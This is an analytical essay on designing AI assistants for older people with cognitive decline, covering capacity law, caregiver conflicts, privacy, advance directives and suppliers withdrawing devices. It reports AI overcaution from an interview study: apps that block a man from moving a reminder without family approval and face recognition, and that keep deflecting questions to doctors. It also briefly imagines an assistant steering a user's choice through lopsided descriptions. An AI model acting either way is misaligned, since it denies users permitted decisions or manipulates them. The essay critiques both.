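Decision-making capacity is the ability to make a particular decision at a particular time. Under the Mental Capacity Act 2005, which covers England and Wales, a person lacks capacity if an impairment or disturbance of the mind or brain leaves them unable to do at least one of four things: understand the relevant information, retain it, weigh it, or communicate a decision by any means. They need to retain the information only long enough to decide, so Joan can have capacity for a choice at noon even if she has forgotten it by six. The Act does not apply in Arizona, but its principles are clear enough to test a design against.

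A person's capacity can vary with the decision and over time. Derbyshire County Council's *Mental Capacity Act 2005*, a web page for residents, describes the law as protecting people who can't make particular decisions while helping them take part as much as they can. Joan may be able to decide about a tablet but not about a loan secured on her house. An infection can leave an older person confused for a week, but a decision about selling her house can usually wait until she recovers.

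According to the official commentary on the *Mental Capacity Act 2005*, everyone must presume a person has capacity until someone proves otherwise. They must take "all practicable steps" to help her decide before concluding that she can't, for example by talking to her somewhere she feels comfortable. People with capacity may make choices that others find eccentric, and an unwise decision doesn't by itself prove incapacity. If she lacks capacity, whoever decides for her must act in her best interests and consider whether a less restrictive option would do.

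Martin's evidence is that Joan skipped three tablets, which may show only that she made a choice he dislikes. He could ask her what the tablet is for and what might happen if she misses it. If she says that it lowers her risk of a stroke but disrupts her singing, she understands the decision and has weighed it. If she says the tablet is for her eyes, there is more reason to doubt her capacity, but someone should explain the tablet's purpose to her before drawing any conclusion. An unwise choice can still be a reason to check someone's capacity, especially if it is out of character.

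### Deciding for someone and helping her decide

In substitute decision-making, someone else, such as a court-appointed guardian, makes the decision. Supported decision-making means helping a person reach and express her own decision. If Joan had to choose between staying at home and moving into assisted living, a supporter could visit the place with her in the morning, when she thinks most clearly, and go through the costs one at a time. The assistant could read the options aloud as often as she liked. It could also steer her without anyone noticing, for instance by describing the risks of staying at home in detail but giving only one sentence to the drawbacks of moving.

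The Act in England and Wales allows both supported and substitute decision-making, with substitution as a last resort. Article 12 of the UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities, which the General Assembly adopted in 2006, has prompted a long dispute over whether substitution should be available at all. The article recognises that disabled people have legal capacity on an equal basis with others. Legal capacity is the standing to hold rights and exercise them, for example by signing a lease. It differs from mental capacity, which is the decision-making ability that assessors test.

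In 2014 the UN committee that monitors the convention published its *General Comment No. 1*, which interprets Article 12 strictly. It holds that governments may not remove a person's legal capacity for failing a test of mental capacity, and that countries should replace substitute decision-making with supported decision-making. If nobody can find out what the person wants even after serious efforts, others should act on the best interpretation of her will and preferences rather than their view of her best interests.

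One argument for the committee's position is that capacity tests fall mainly on disabled people, while nobody assesses a healthy man of 40 who spends his savings on a boat. Another is that assessors may mistake a lack of help for a lack of ability. Critics reply that some people, such as those in a coma or severe delirium, can't form a decision even with excellent help. Someone else must then decide, and calling that decision an interpretation of the patient's will may only hide who made it. Freeman and colleagues (2015) argued in *The Lancet Psychiatry* that a complete ban on substitute decisions would undermine other rights, including the right to health. When Canada and Australia joined the convention, they declared that they understood it to permit substitute decisions in some circumstances.

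For most of Joan's requests, both sides would have the assistant help her understand and then do as she says. They disagree about dangerous requests that she doesn't seem to understand even with help. A designer can avoid some of these conflicts with safeguards that apply to everybody. If a bank holds every customer's first large payment to a stranger for a day, it protects Joan without classifying her as incapable.

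### Should an assistant judge capacity?

A conversational assistant could collect some of the evidence that a human assessor looks for. It could explain what the tablet does, ask Joan to put that in her own words, and return to the subject ten minutes later. But Joan may sound confused because her hearing aid has a flat battery, or because a stroke damaged her speech and left her reasoning intact. A fluent answer can also mislead, because some people with damage to the front of the brain can explain a danger well and then fail to act on what they said.

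A person's behaviour sometimes shows problems that don't come up in conversation. *Unremarkable to Remarkable AI Agent* (Chang, Reig and colleagues, 2025) includes a woman's account of her 92-year-old mother-in-law, who had knocked about four side mirrors off her car and kept driving. Her children said nothing, and she stopped only when a mechanic refused to pass the car at its inspection. A record of the broken mirrors would have been good evidence about her driving, but poor evidence about whether she could choose her own doctor. Similarly, a record of Joan's missed tablets doesn't include her reasons for missing them.

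An assistant would also judge capacity far more often than any doctor does. A doctor might assess Joan once, before an operation. If the assistant assessed her at each of five requests a day and wrongly found her incapable only 1% of the time, it would make about 18 such mistakes a year (5 × 365 × 0.01).

A mistake of that kind takes a decision away from someone who could have made it, and she may learn to stop asking. The opposite mistake leaves someone alone with a decision she doesn't understand, such as sending $9,000 to a caller who claims to be from her bank. The harm from either mistake depends on what the assistant does next. If it responds to doubt by explaining the payment again, holding it for a day and offering to ring someone Joan has chosen, she loses a day if she is competent. If it hands control of her account to Martin, she could lose control over all her payments from it,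 for much longer than a day.

It therefore seems reasonable for an assistant to notice signs of confusion and respond with a check that a soft paternalist would accept. It shouldn't make the finding of incapacity that transfers her decisions to someone else. That finding requires a person who can meet her, notice the flat battery, and answer for the conclusion if she challenges it.

### Protections that suit some users and constrain others

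Many AI products for people with cognitive impairment already limit what their users can do alone. *Balancing Safety and Autonomy* (Meng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied how this works in practice for 45 people with a clinical diagnosis: 22 with mild impairment, 12 with moderate and 11 with severe. The researchers interviewed 31 of them directly, for 35 to 55 minutes each. Relatives or doctors described the other 14, all 11 with severe impairment and three with moderate impairment.

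About half of the 45 used assistants that answer medical questions, and 28 used health-management apps. Fifteen used conversational memory or reasoning exercises, and 12 used chatbots for company. The researchers used the interviews to identify five mechanisms that recurred across these products.

| Mechanism | What the system does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| AI capability constraint | Limits what it will answer, or how firmly | A man asked if his dizziness was serious; the system listed possibilities and told him to contact a doctor |
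| Human oversight embedding | Brings in another person before the user acts | A man had to show an answer to his daughter, who told him what to do |
| Cognitive engagement maintenance | Prompts the user to remember and reason | When a man couldn't find his medicine, the system asked if he had opened a certain drawer the day before |
| Human–AI relationship regulation | Limits long chats and suggests other company or activities | A chatbot stopped talking and told a man to go and do something else |
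| Risk transparency and control | Discloses recording and risks, and offers settings to manage them | A woman's son decided which settings to turn on |

The third mechanism keeps users involved in thinking a problem through. Meng and colleagues class the other four as protective because they reduce risk by limiting the system or giving other people a say.

One 60-year-old man with mild impairment wanted to change the time of a reminder. He thought he could press a button, but the app asked for confirmation from his family and then required a second person's face recognition, so he couldn't make the change alone. Meng and colleagues point out that the requirement also let the activity continue when the system treated it as unsafe for him to handle by himself. That would be a fair defence if the reminder were for a medicine with strict timing, but it is hard to see what harm a second person's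 face recognition prevents when the change is moving lunch by half an hour. The same man found the app's constant questions exhausting and said that "this kind of care" was suffocating him.

Almost everyone with mild impairment and many people with moderate impairment described tensions of this kind. A man whose system kept telling him to consult his family said he was an adult and should have his own dignity. Another wanted only a general idea about a health question and was tired of hearing that he should ask a doctor. A woman complained that she had been able to do some tasks by herself, and that the extra steps, extra people and limits on information had become a burden of their own. Warnings could also fail, as when one woman stopped what she was doing because a message told her to contact her family, though she hadn't fully understood it.

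Doctors and relatives mostly valued the same protections. One doctor was glad when a system indicated that its answer was uncertain, because patients might otherwise absorb wrong information. People with severe impairment may well need limits on the information they receive, and some people with moderate impairment welcomed them. A 69-year-old man said restricted information would have made him angry before his illness got worse, but it now suited him.

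Accounts of people with severe impairment contained almost no conflict. Meng and colleagues warn against reading this as success. These users opened the systems less often and wanted simpler things from them, such as being told what to do next. Carers often chose the options and left the user to do the last step. Some users may also have lost the ability to notice a restriction or object to it; one relative said that a woman with severe impairment "just does whatever she's told".

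The study's design gives another reason for caution. Conflict faded at the point where the researchers switched from asking users to asking their carers. They also removed or reworded carers' statements about what a user felt. This was careful, but it left hidden frustration in the severe group almost no way to appear in the results. We can't tell from these interviews whether the severe group was content, resigned or unheard.

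The direct interviews have weaknesses too. They relied on people with memory problems to recall how software had behaved, with no logs to check their accounts against. Each person took part only once, so the study didn't track how users' attitudes changed as their illness progressed. The carers knew the patients from different settings, since doctors saw them mainly in clinics and relatives lived with them. (The paper reports seven doctors and seven relatives in one place, but six doctors and eight relatives in another.) The study is good evidence that people with mild impairment resent some protections, but it didn't measure whether any protection prevented harm, so it can't show which ones are worth keeping despite the resentment.

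Meng and colleagues recommend protections that adjust to the user, partly by tracking signals such as slow responses or signs of frustration. That would help a man who is tired of questions, but a slow response may only mean that the user has stiff fingers. It would be safer to use these signals to change how the system explains things, and let the user or a human assessor decide whether someone else must approve the user's choices. Meng and colleagues also suggest letting users mark the decisions they consider their own, which the man with the reminder could have done in a minute.

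### Whom the assistant works for

Suppose a home-care agency visits Joan twice a week. She tells the assistant to cancel Tuesday's visit because she is having lunch with a friend. Martin wants the visit to go ahead, and the agency wants the assistant to report every cancellation to its office. Martin set up the account and the agency may be paying for part of the service, but neither fact shows that Joan has lost the right to cancel a visit.

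London and colleagues argue that an assistant with access to the most private parts of someone's life should act as a fiduciary, meaning it must put that person's interests first, as a lawyer does for a client. Their 2023 paper covers only people who buy and run the assistant themselves, and leaves assistants installed by relatives like Martin for later work. Developers sometimes state similar aims. In *Building a Companion*, Berlinger (2026) analysed documents by and for the team behind ElliQ, a companion robot for older people living alone, and found an emphasis on supporting the user's own goals and relationships. Such documents show what a team intends, but the robot may act differently when a relative and a user disagree.

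Chang, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic Agent Affiliation*, showed storyboards of possible conflicts to 18 healthy older adults and to 10 people in early cognitive decline, each with a carer. In one, an assistant goes with a woman to an appointment, and her son later asks it what happened. Participants expected the assistant to work for the older person at first and gradually more for carers as that person declined. Those without children were more willing to hand control to the assistant.

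The 2025 study, by much the same team, used the same method with 16 healthy older adults and nine pairs, each made up of an older person with memory problems and a relative. The healthy older adults wanted an assistant that stayed in the background and did only what they told it. People with memory problems wanted it to take a more active role and speak up for them when they no longer could. Some of their relatives wanted the final say, while one husband thought a good enough assistant should take part in the decisions.

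People in decline expected the assistant to work for their carers but also wanted it to be their own advocate. These findings are compatible if "working for the carers" can mean two things. Martin might give instructions on Joan's behalf because she no longer can, in which case the assistant still serves Joan and should question an instruction that plainly harms her. Or the assistant might serve Martin's convenience. Participants wanted to spare their carers work, but that was their own aim, so an assistant that acts on it can still be serving them.

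All of these people were reacting to stories about machines they had never used. The pairs were also interviewed together, so a woman who feared her husband's control may not have said so in front of him. The groups were loosely defined too. In the 2025 study, several people who called themselves healthy also reported memory problems, and only one participant had a diagnosis of mild cognitive impairment.

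For the cancelled visit, a workable rule is that Joan's instruction stands while she has capacity for that decision. If she loses it, the person with legal authority over that decision can speak for her. Paying the bill or holding the password doesn't confer that authority. In England, according to East Sussex County Council's *A guide to the Mental Capacity Act 2005*, a trained independent advocate must take part when someone lacks capacity, has no family, friends or legal representative, and faces serious medical treatment or a long-term move into hospital or a care home. The guide also lists informal meetings and complaints procedures for settling disagreements. If Martin and the agency give the assistant contradictory orders, it could tell them and Joan about the conflict and refer them to a similar process rather than choose between the orders.

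### What relatives find out

Lee, Deshields and colleagues (2025), in *Can You Keep a Secret?*, interviewed ten older people who felt their minds were declining more than age would explain, along with one carer each. They met each pair three times over about three weeks. The older people kept some control by choosing who helped with what, and they hid from their adult children how much help they were getting. Many also gave up everyday tasks to avoid burdening anyone. Lee and colleagues think this may have brought closer the move out of their homes that they wanted to avoid.

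An assistant that shared one care calendar with the whole family would immediately end that arrangement. Joan might be happy for the other singers to know that she needs help with her buttons but not want Martin to know. Secrecy can do harm, because a son who believes his mother is coping won't offer help that she needs. But she can still tell him later, whereas she can't undo a disclosure the assistant has already made. This is a good reason for the assistant to disclose little at first and let her add to it.

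Participants in the 2025 study worried in particular about their driving. One woman with memory problems feared that an assistant could "rat you out" if her children asked how she had driven that weekend. Relatives also objected to constant reports. A wife said alerts about her husband's driving would only stress her, though she didn't want him to hurt anybody. Other people with memory problems wanted their children to know if they began making frequent mistakes, so a single privacy setting can't satisfy everyone.

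Joan could instead decide item by item who learns what. She might agree that Martin is told about her tablets only if she misses four in a row, and is never told where the taxi takes her. She should be able to ask at any time what he has received. Relatives sometimes exploit older people, and an assistant that reports unusual payments only to Martin would not protect Joan if he were the one taking the money. The nearest helper is not always a reliable check either. Five of the ten carers in Lee's study reported cognitive decline of their own at times, and one of them might have supplied the second face for the man's reminder.

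Danger to other people can justify telling someone against the user's wishes, but the family may be the wrong people to tell. *Patient Autonomy, Public Safety, and Drivers with Cognitive Decline*, an article in the UC Irvine Law Review, estimates that between a quarter and a half of Americans with mild to moderate dementia still drive. Doctors who notice a risk may ignore it or press relatives to take away the keys, and people sometimes sue relatives who don't take them. The article proposes a direct link between doctors and the licensing authority, with clear responsibilities for each. If a car's software detected dangerous driving, a report through such a channel would reach someone who could arrange a test, and relatives would not have to police the driver themselves.

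### Instructions for a later self

People can settle some of these matters while they still have the capacity to decide. In an advance directive for driving, for example, a driver names the person who will tell her to stop. The directive usually has no legal force, so she can still refuse. It helps mainly because she chose that person while she was thinking clearly, which makes it harder for her to dismiss the message as an insult or a plot.

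London and colleagues (2026) make a more general case for planning ahead. They use the term "agency transfer point" for the moment when a person can no longer do something important and someone else must take responsibility for it. An AI system may postpone that moment, but it will still arrive if the person declines further. The tablet assistant might let Joan manage her medicines for three more years, after which somebody would still have to take over. London and colleagues consider requiring older people to make a contingency plan before they may use such a system.

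A plan would be useful because it would avoid having to choose Joan's successor in an emergency. Making it compulsory is harder to defend for someone who can't realistically opt out, because a woman who finds the subject unbearable would also lose the help. The company could ask her at the start, ask again each year, and accept "I don't want to discuss it" as an answer. Timing would still be difficult. In the 2025 study, many healthy older adults rejected an assistant because they feared that adopting one would make dementia more likely, yet they expected it to know them intimately if they developed dementia.

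A 70-year-old woman with memory problems in that study wanted more than a plan. She thought the assistant should be part of her legal papers, with instructions on how she wanted to live her last days, written while she still had her faculties. Philosophers call an instruction that binds one's later self a Ulysses contract, after the hero who had his crew tie him to the mast and ignore his pleas while the Sirens sang. The spell on Ulysses would pass and he could then thank his crew, but a woman with advancing dementia may never return to the view she held when she wrote her instructions.

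### Ronald Dworkin and Rebecca Dresser

The best-known dispute about such orders concerns Margo, a woman with Alzheimer's disease whom Andrew Firlik described in 1991, when he was a medical student. She read mystery novels, though her place in the book jumped around from day to day, and she repeatedly painted the same picture. Firlik thought she was one of the happiest people he had known. In *Life's Dominion* (1993), the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin asked what doctors should do if Margo, years earlier, had signed a document refusing treatment for any other life-threatening illness she might get once she had Alzheimer's.

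Dworkin thought they should follow the document. He distinguished experiential interests, in how life feels, from critical interests, in living the kind of life one believes is good. A woman who valued independence above everything has a critical interest in not spending the end of her life as someone she would have pitied, even if she is cheerful at the time. He also argued that autonomy matters because it lets people shape their lives according to their own character. Margo has lost that ability, so in his view her present wishes lack the authority of her earlier ones.

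Rebecca Dresser, a professor of law and medical ethics, replied in *Dworkin on Dementia* (1995) that many people take life a day at a time and don't try to give it an overall shape. She argued that people who sign directives may know little about what dementia is like, and can't revise the directive once they find out. A patient with dementia also has interests now; Margo, for example, enjoys her life. Dresser also raised the possibility that dementia changes someone so deeply that the earlier person has no more right than a stranger to make decisions for the later one.

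In 1999 the philosopher Agnieszka Jaworska took a position between them, arguing that many people with Alzheimer's can still value things, which is more than wanting them. A man who is proud of helping with research into his disease holds a conviction about how to live, even if he needs others to work out how to act on it. If she is right, Dworkin's argument starts to apply later in the illness than he supposed.

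Suppose Joan, at 81, gives her assistant three instructions and tells it to ignore anything she later says to the contrary. At 88, she has moderate dementia and contradicts all three.

| Instruction at 81 | Request at 88 | On Ronald Dworkin's view | On Dresser's view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Don't take me to choir once I can't follow the music | To go to choir, where she hums along happily | Keep her at home, if the instruction reflects how she wanted her life to go | Take her |
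| Never let me send money to someone who rings me | To send $9,000 to a caller | Refuse | Refuse, because the loss would harm her now |
| Keep reminding me about my tablets, whatever I say | To stop the alarm, which now frightens her | Keep her on the tablets, but find a gentler reminder | Stop the alarm, and keep the tablets if they still do her good |

The two views agree about the money because Dresser defends Joan's present interests, which can differ from what she asks for. They can nearly agree about the tablets, since Joan at 81 cared about avoiding a stroke and had no deep attachment to a particular noise. They disagree only about choir, and even there Dworkin's view supports the instruction only if it came from something central to her life, such as a lifelong pride in singing well. The instruction carries much less weight if she was just embarrassed that week by a friend who had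 lost her place.

Margo's case also differs from Joan's in how people would carry out the instruction. Doctors might withhold a treatment from Margo once, and she might never know. To keep Joan from choir, the assistant would have to refuse her a taxi every Thursday, or lie to her about it, and she would be upset each time. She can't drive or take a bus, so she would have no other way to get there. Choir is an everyday pleasure that endangers nobody, so her weekly distress is a strong reason to let her go, and she probably didn't take it into account when she gave the instruction at 81.

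None of this applies while Joan still has capacity for the decision. Dworkin gave earlier wishes priority only once a person has lost capacity, so if Joan changes her mind at 82 after thinking it over, her new instruction replaces the old one on either view. Similarly, under the Mental Capacity Act, a person can withdraw an advance refusal of medical treatment whenever she has capacity, and the refusal is invalid if she has since acted in a way clearly inconsistent with it. An assistant that took "ignore what I say later" literally would hold Joan to a remark she made the year before, even though she could still decide for herself.

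The assistant can do most to prevent this when Joan first gives the instruction. It can ask for her reasons, record them in her own words, and suggest that she name someone to judge whether the time has come. It can ask her at 81 whether she would still want to stay at home on Thursdays if she could no longer follow the music but loved being there.

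## The supplier's power over users who cannot leave

Joan's instructions for her later years depend on the assistant still running when she is 88, but the company behind it could shut it down next month, double the price, drop the tablet reminders or change the voice she has got used to. A supplier has power over a dependent user when it can withdraw, reprice, restrict or alter something she can't replace. The company can do the same to a commuter, but he would switch to a competitor.

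### Power that nobody has misused

Suppose the taxi company has treated Joan well for two years and intends to continue. The philosopher Philip Pettit would still find something wrong with their relationship. He works in the republican tradition, which goes back to ancient Rome and holds that a slave with a kind master is still not free.

Pettit (2026), in *Domination and Subordination*, counts someone as interfering with a choice if they remove an option, replace it (by attaching a penalty, for example), misrepresent it, or credibly threaten to do any of these. They dominate the person choosing if they can interfere more or less at will, even if they never do. In his example, an employer could fire a worker for speaking out about the government but lets the worker speak at election time, so the worker speaks only with the employer's permission. American colonists objected to a similar power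 in the 1760s, as Pettit explained in *Persuasion*. Parliament had repealed the Stamp Act but declared that it could tax them again whenever it wished.

Pettit's test is whether people can look each other in the eye without good reason for fear or deference. Joan fails it if she has reason not to complain about where the car stops, in case the company closes her account. Having that reason is enough, even if she is too bold to care or has never read the terms. O'Shea, in *Disability and Domination*, names fearful uncertainty and servility as typical effects of such power. Pettit adds that a dominator must know what it is able to do. A company can't escape the charge of domination by not finding out who depends on it, because it knows it can close any account.

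Closing a service is less clearly a form of interference. A remote update that stops Joan's chair from climbing kerbs removes an option she had, while a company that stops running taxis merely stops helping her. *Civic Republican Medical Ethics*, also by Tom O'Shea, argues that some refusals do interfere, such as a pharmacist's refusal, without good reason, to sell an urgently needed medicine. It argues that a monopolist who exploits sick people by raising the medicine's price enormously also interferes. O'Shea calls the power to give or withhold other kinds of help "assistive arbitrary power". He leaves open whether it amounts to domination, but thinks it can have similar effects when someone's basic needs are at stake and leaving would be costly, as with Joan's reliance on the taxi on choir nights.

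Critics object that this makes domination far too common. Marilyn Friedman points out that anyone able to help a woman up the stairs could also throw her down them. One reply, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Domination* (2018), is that domination depends on what people can do without being punished. A carer who would go to prison for pushing the woman has much less power over her than one who wouldn't. By the same reasoning, a penalty for abandoning Joan would reduce the taxi company's power over her, but a promise on its blog never to abandon her would not, because the company could break it without being punished.

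Republican theorists disagree about how much a rule can achieve. Frank Lovett argued in his earlier work that power stops being arbitrary once public, reliably enforced rules constrain it. A binding rule of six months' notice would largely meet that standard, even if the company's own lawyers had drafted it. Pettit wants the people under the power to share control of it, so he would ask whether passengers like Joan had any say in the rule.

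Pettit's account is a poor fit for companies that fail. A firm that has run out of money doesn't close at will, and its managers may be as distressed as its customers. Any claim Joan has against such a company needs another basis.

### Duties that come from vulnerability

Robert Goodin argued in *Vulnerabilities and Responsibilities* (1985) that the special duties most people accept toward their families, friends and clients come from the other person's vulnerability, whether or not anyone promised anything. The traditional explanation is that people have these duties because they took them on.

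*The Vulnerability Principle*, a commentary on Goodin's book *Protecting the Vulnerable*, argues that vulnerability in this sense always involves a particular agent and a particular harm. For example, Joan is vulnerable to the taxi company when it comes to getting home on Thursdays, but not when it comes to taking her tablets. The duty to prevent a harm falls on those with a special ability to do so. The company has that ability, and it also helped to create the vulnerability, because Joan's friends got out of the habit of driving her once she had the taxi.

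The company might reply that Joan accepted terms letting it stop at any time. *Vulnerability vs. Voluntarism* reports Goodin's view that duties to a dependent party come before any bargain and limit its terms. On his view, Joan's acceptance doesn't settle what the company owes her. Jeffrey Obler disputed part of this in *Defending the Welfare State* (1986), denying that duties to needy strangers have the same source as duties to family. But even if Obler is right, the company is hardly a stranger to Joan, since it took her money and invited her to rely on it.

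In *Self-Reliance Versus the Welfare State* (1985), Goodin thought it more objectionable to rely on relatives than to rely equally heavily on the state, because relatives have discretion over what they give, while officials administering a legal right need not have any. A company that can end its service whenever it likes has the same kind of discretion as a relative, but lacks the affection a relative would have for the person who depends on them.

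Anders Sandberg, in *Your eyes will be discontinued*, asks what a company owes once its device has become part of someone's body. His main difficulty, as quoted in BioEdge's *‘Beep, beep, beep’*, is that nobody can have a duty to do the impossible, so a bankrupt company can't owe its users support. He is right once the company is bankrupt, but a company that could foresee failing its users may have had a duty to prepare while it still had money.

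### When suppliers stopped

Second Sight's Argus II retinal implant gave limited vision to people who had gone blind from retinitis pigmentosa, an inherited disease. A camera on a pair of glasses sent images to a processor on the user's belt, which controlled 60 electrodes on the retina. Second Sight won approval in the European Union in 2011 and in the United States in 2013, according to *Brain-computer interface commercialization*. One user could make out a singer's shape on stage and the stripes of a crosswalk. Worldwide, 388 people received the implant, according to Nadolskis, Turkstra and colleagues (2024) in *Aligning Visual Prosthetic Development With Implantee Needs*.

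*Brain-computer interface commercialization* reports that Second Sight began withdrawing the Argus II in 2019 and suspended technical help for existing users the next year. In March 2020 the company laid off nearly 80% of its staff, and a user named Ross Doerr learned of the layoffs from one of its vision therapists, according to Upworthy Science. Patient Safety Learning's *Bionic eyes* cites a BBC report about another user, whose processor broke that November and left him with no vision and no support. *An update on visual prosthesis* gives the implants' working life as about five years, so they were likely to need repairs.

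The company stayed in business after it stopped supporting these users. It merged with a maker of drug implants in 2022 to form Vivani Medical, and a subsidiary, Cortigent, took over the work on Orion, a newer implant that stimulates the brain directly. According to Neurotech Reports' *Vendors Report Progress with Cortical Visual Prosthetics*, Vivani announced plans in 2025 to spin Cortigent off. Sandberg's point about bankruptcy therefore only partly excuses the successor companies.

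Moxie was a $799 talking robot that Embodied marketed for autistic children, according to the OECD's *Embodied Shutdown Bricks Moxie AI Robots, Families Suffer* (2024). In December 2024 the company told customers that it was closing and that the robots would probably stop working within days, Axios reported in *Maker of AI robots for kids abruptly shutters* (2024). An investor had withdrawn at the last minute, according to Embodied's *Closing FAQs*. The company offered no refunds, though it hoped to prioritise customers who had bought a robot in the previous 30 days if the business was sold. Neither the FAQs nor a later notice included the number of families who had a Moxie.

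The FAQs also said that nobody could run Moxie without the company's servers, but within weeks the team had found a way. Embodied's *OpenMoxie Release* offered free software that lets owners run the robot from a computer at home. Owners had to install a final update before the servers closed, by 30 January 2025 at the latest, and the company referred anyone who got stuck to a Reddit forum.

Makers of powered wheelchairs often control the parts, manuals and software codes needed for repairs. In a 2022 survey of 141 wheelchair users by PIRG, an American group that campaigns for repair laws, most said they typically waited at least four weeks for a repair. Manufacturers reply that a bad repair could injure the user. That is a good reason to require training, but not to withhold manuals from trained mechanics.

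In 2024 a minor battery fault left Michael Straight, a paralysed former jockey, unable to use the exoskeleton he walked in. According to 404 Media, the manufacturer at first refused to repair it because it was more than five years old. He got it working again after the story spread, but a remedy that depends on publicity won't help users whose stories no journalist picks up.

OpenAI removed its GPT-4o model from ChatGPT in August 2025, restored it for paying users within days after complaints, and retired it from ChatGPT in February 2026. The company said only 0.1% of users were still choosing it each day. Some of those who objected described themselves as disabled, but the figure doesn't count them separately, and 0.1% of ChatGPT's users can still be a great many people. In March 2025 Amazon removed a setting that had let some Echo speakers handle requests without sending voice recordings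 to its servers. A blind owner who ran her kitchen by voice could either accept the change or give up the speaker.

These last two cases are much less well documented than the implants. They show that suppliers change such services on their own schedule, but not how many dependent users had to give up an activity as a result.

### Losing a function and missing a companion

When a product ends, people can lose the ability to do something, and they can also grieve for the product. The lost ability and the grief often occur together but call for different remedies.

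| Change | Possible loss of function | Possible distress |
|---|---|---|
| Argus II support ends | Seeing a crosswalk | Fear that the implant will fail |
| Moxie's servers close | Practice at communicating and managing emotions | Grief for a friend |
| An exoskeleton's battery fails | Walking | Humiliation at having to beg for a repair |
| Joan's assistant changes its voice | None, unless she stops noticing the reminders | Feeling that a stranger is in the kitchen |

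AppleInsider's *The death of a robot designed for autistic children*, by the father of an autistic boy, describes what Moxie taught and how sad its end would be. Popular Science's *‘I love you… goodbye’* describes an owner telling her robot that she loves it. The letter Embodied wrote to help parents explain the closure to their children could ease the grief, but it wouldn't replace the lessons. OpenMoxie might ease the grief and replace the lessons for families who could install it.

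The loss of function can be smaller than the headlines suggest. Nadolskis and colleagues interviewed four users of the Argus II visual implant and two users of the Orion about 12 everyday activities, such as cooking and getting around. When asked how often they used the implant, they most often answered "never", and nobody used it for reading, preparing meals or managing medicines. Their canes, guide dogs and phone apps worked better. One man used his implant every day, mainly to find his way along streets. Researchers in the field had expected far more use.

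All six kept their implants, though, and the four with an Argus II gave their answers after support had ended. Doerr had mostly stopped using his, partly because he was angry at the company and partly because he was afraid of wearing it out. He stopped because of the withdrawal, so his disuse doesn't show that the withdrawal did him no harm. Doctors who followed 13 recipients long term found that none still used the device, but nearly half would have chosen to get it again.

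An update that distresses Joan can also leave her unable to do things she could do before. A younger customer might grumble for a week about a redesigned app, but someone with mild cognitive impairment may never learn the new menu. The company could check for this by comparing how many doses of medication its older users miss in the months before and after an update. If the number doubles, the update has made it harder for them to take their medication.

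### What suppliers could owe

Giving users notice of a closure is the least burdensome duty to place on a supplier. Embodied's terms let it stop its service at any time, and it described its few days' warning as a courtesy that no law specifically required. With six months' warning, Martin could organise a rota of lifts for choir. Notice is less useful to someone with an implant, who has nothing to switch to. Announcing a likely closure can also help cause it, because customers and investors leave when they hear of trouble. A company could instead be required to tell an independent trustee in confidence when its cash ran low, and to tell users once closure became likely.

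Continued support costs more. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a robot's servers and a small help desk cost $30,000 a month to run, however many people use the robot. A six-month reserve is then $180,000, or 45 cents per user for 400,000 users but $450 per user for 400, which is about the number of people who received an Argus II. The duty is therefore heaviest on companies that serve small groups with unusual needs. The company would also have to keep the money in an outside trust, because otherwise creditors could take it.

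The objection that heavy duties would deter anyone from serving disabled people is a serious one, because a rule that had kept the Argus II off the market would have denied it to the recipients who say they would choose it again. Users of a newer retinal implant, PRIMA, could one day be as stranded as Second Sight's. Science Corporation launched PRIMA in 2026 for people with advanced macular degeneration, a leading cause of blindness, and can sell it in 30 European countries, according to Medical Design & Development's *Brain Implant Restores Functional Vision in Patients with Macular Degeneration*.

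The objection is a stronger argument against making each small firm bear the whole cost than against the duty itself. Implant makers could pay into a shared fund, as travel companies in some countries do for stranded holidaymakers, or health insurers could cover support as well as the operation. The duty should also depend on how much users stand to lose. A company that puts electrodes in someone's eye should have to fund years of repairs, while the maker of a reminder app could reasonably owe a few months of support.

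A solvent supplier can let others do repairs at little cost by depositing its manuals, codes and software with a third party, who releases them if the company closes or ends support. With OpenMoxie, a team did something similar even as its company was failing, though the result may suit only people who are good with computers. Joan couldn't set up a home server from a forum post, so released software would help her only if a local repairer or charity could install it. For an implant or a wheelchair, someone must also make the parts, and publishing code can expose security holes that nobody is left to fix.

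Portable settings are easy to provide for some products and nearly useless for others. Joan's reminders would fit on a sheet of paper, and the assistant could print them today. The joystick settings that suit her hand may not work on another maker's chair with a different motor. It is also unclear which data belongs to the user. Mozilla Foundation's *Moxie Robot* reports that Embodied could collect records of whether a child hugged the robot, which games they played, and what the company inferred about the child's development. A family might want to share those inferences with a therapist and also be sure that no buyer of the company received them.

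Providing a human alternative is the most expensive duty over time. Crowther and McGregor say that older people in formal care should always have a non-technological option and should be able to change their minds without losing care. That is reasonable to ask of a care provider, which already employs people. A taxi company can't keep drivers on standby forever, but it could pay for human-driven cabs during a transition. If Joan's cab home from choir costs $40, six months of Thursday rides would cost $1,040. The company could afford that for the few riders who have no other way home, provided it let them identify themselves and didn't demand medical proof. After that, the city is a better target for the claim, for the same reasons that apply to a right to refuse AI.

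Complaints matter more when people can't leave, since they have no other way to press for change. *A life of one's own* (De Wispelaere and Casassas, 2014) lists a right of democratic contestation among its remedies for the domination of disabled citizens. O'Shea similarly wants places where patients can challenge those with power over them and get an impartial review. For Joan, a working complaints channel would let her say "it's stopped on the wrong side again" while she is still in the car. The system would record the time and place so that she needn't remember them, and a person would ring her back with an answer. The supplier should also promise that complaining can't affect her account, and let her go to an outside body if it rejects her complaint. The main expense would be staff, who would need to include someone with the authority to move the stopping point, because otherwise her complaints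 would be recorded without the problem being fixed.

### What the law covers

Existing laws deal mostly with how suppliers design and sell their products. The EU's AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689) bans AI systems that exploit a person's vulnerability due to age, disability or social or economic situation, if this materially distorts their behaviour and causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. The 2021 draft, which Crowther and McGregor quoted, covered only systems designed "in order to" distort behaviour, but the final text also covers systems that have this effect, even if it is unintended. The ban has applied since 2 February 2025, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover. It would probably apply to an assistant that used a customer's poor memory to sell her the same costly insurance three times, but it wouldn't apply to a company that switched the assistant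 off.

The European Accessibility Act, a 2019 directive, has applied since 28 June 2025. It requires listed products and services, including smartphones, e-readers, consumer banking and online shops, to be usable by disabled people. Very small service companies are exempt, and other companies can seek an exemption on the grounds that complying would be a disproportionate burden. The list doesn't include powered wheelchairs or feeding robots. A bank that offers an app must make it work with a screen reader, but the directive doesn't stop the bank from withdrawing the app.

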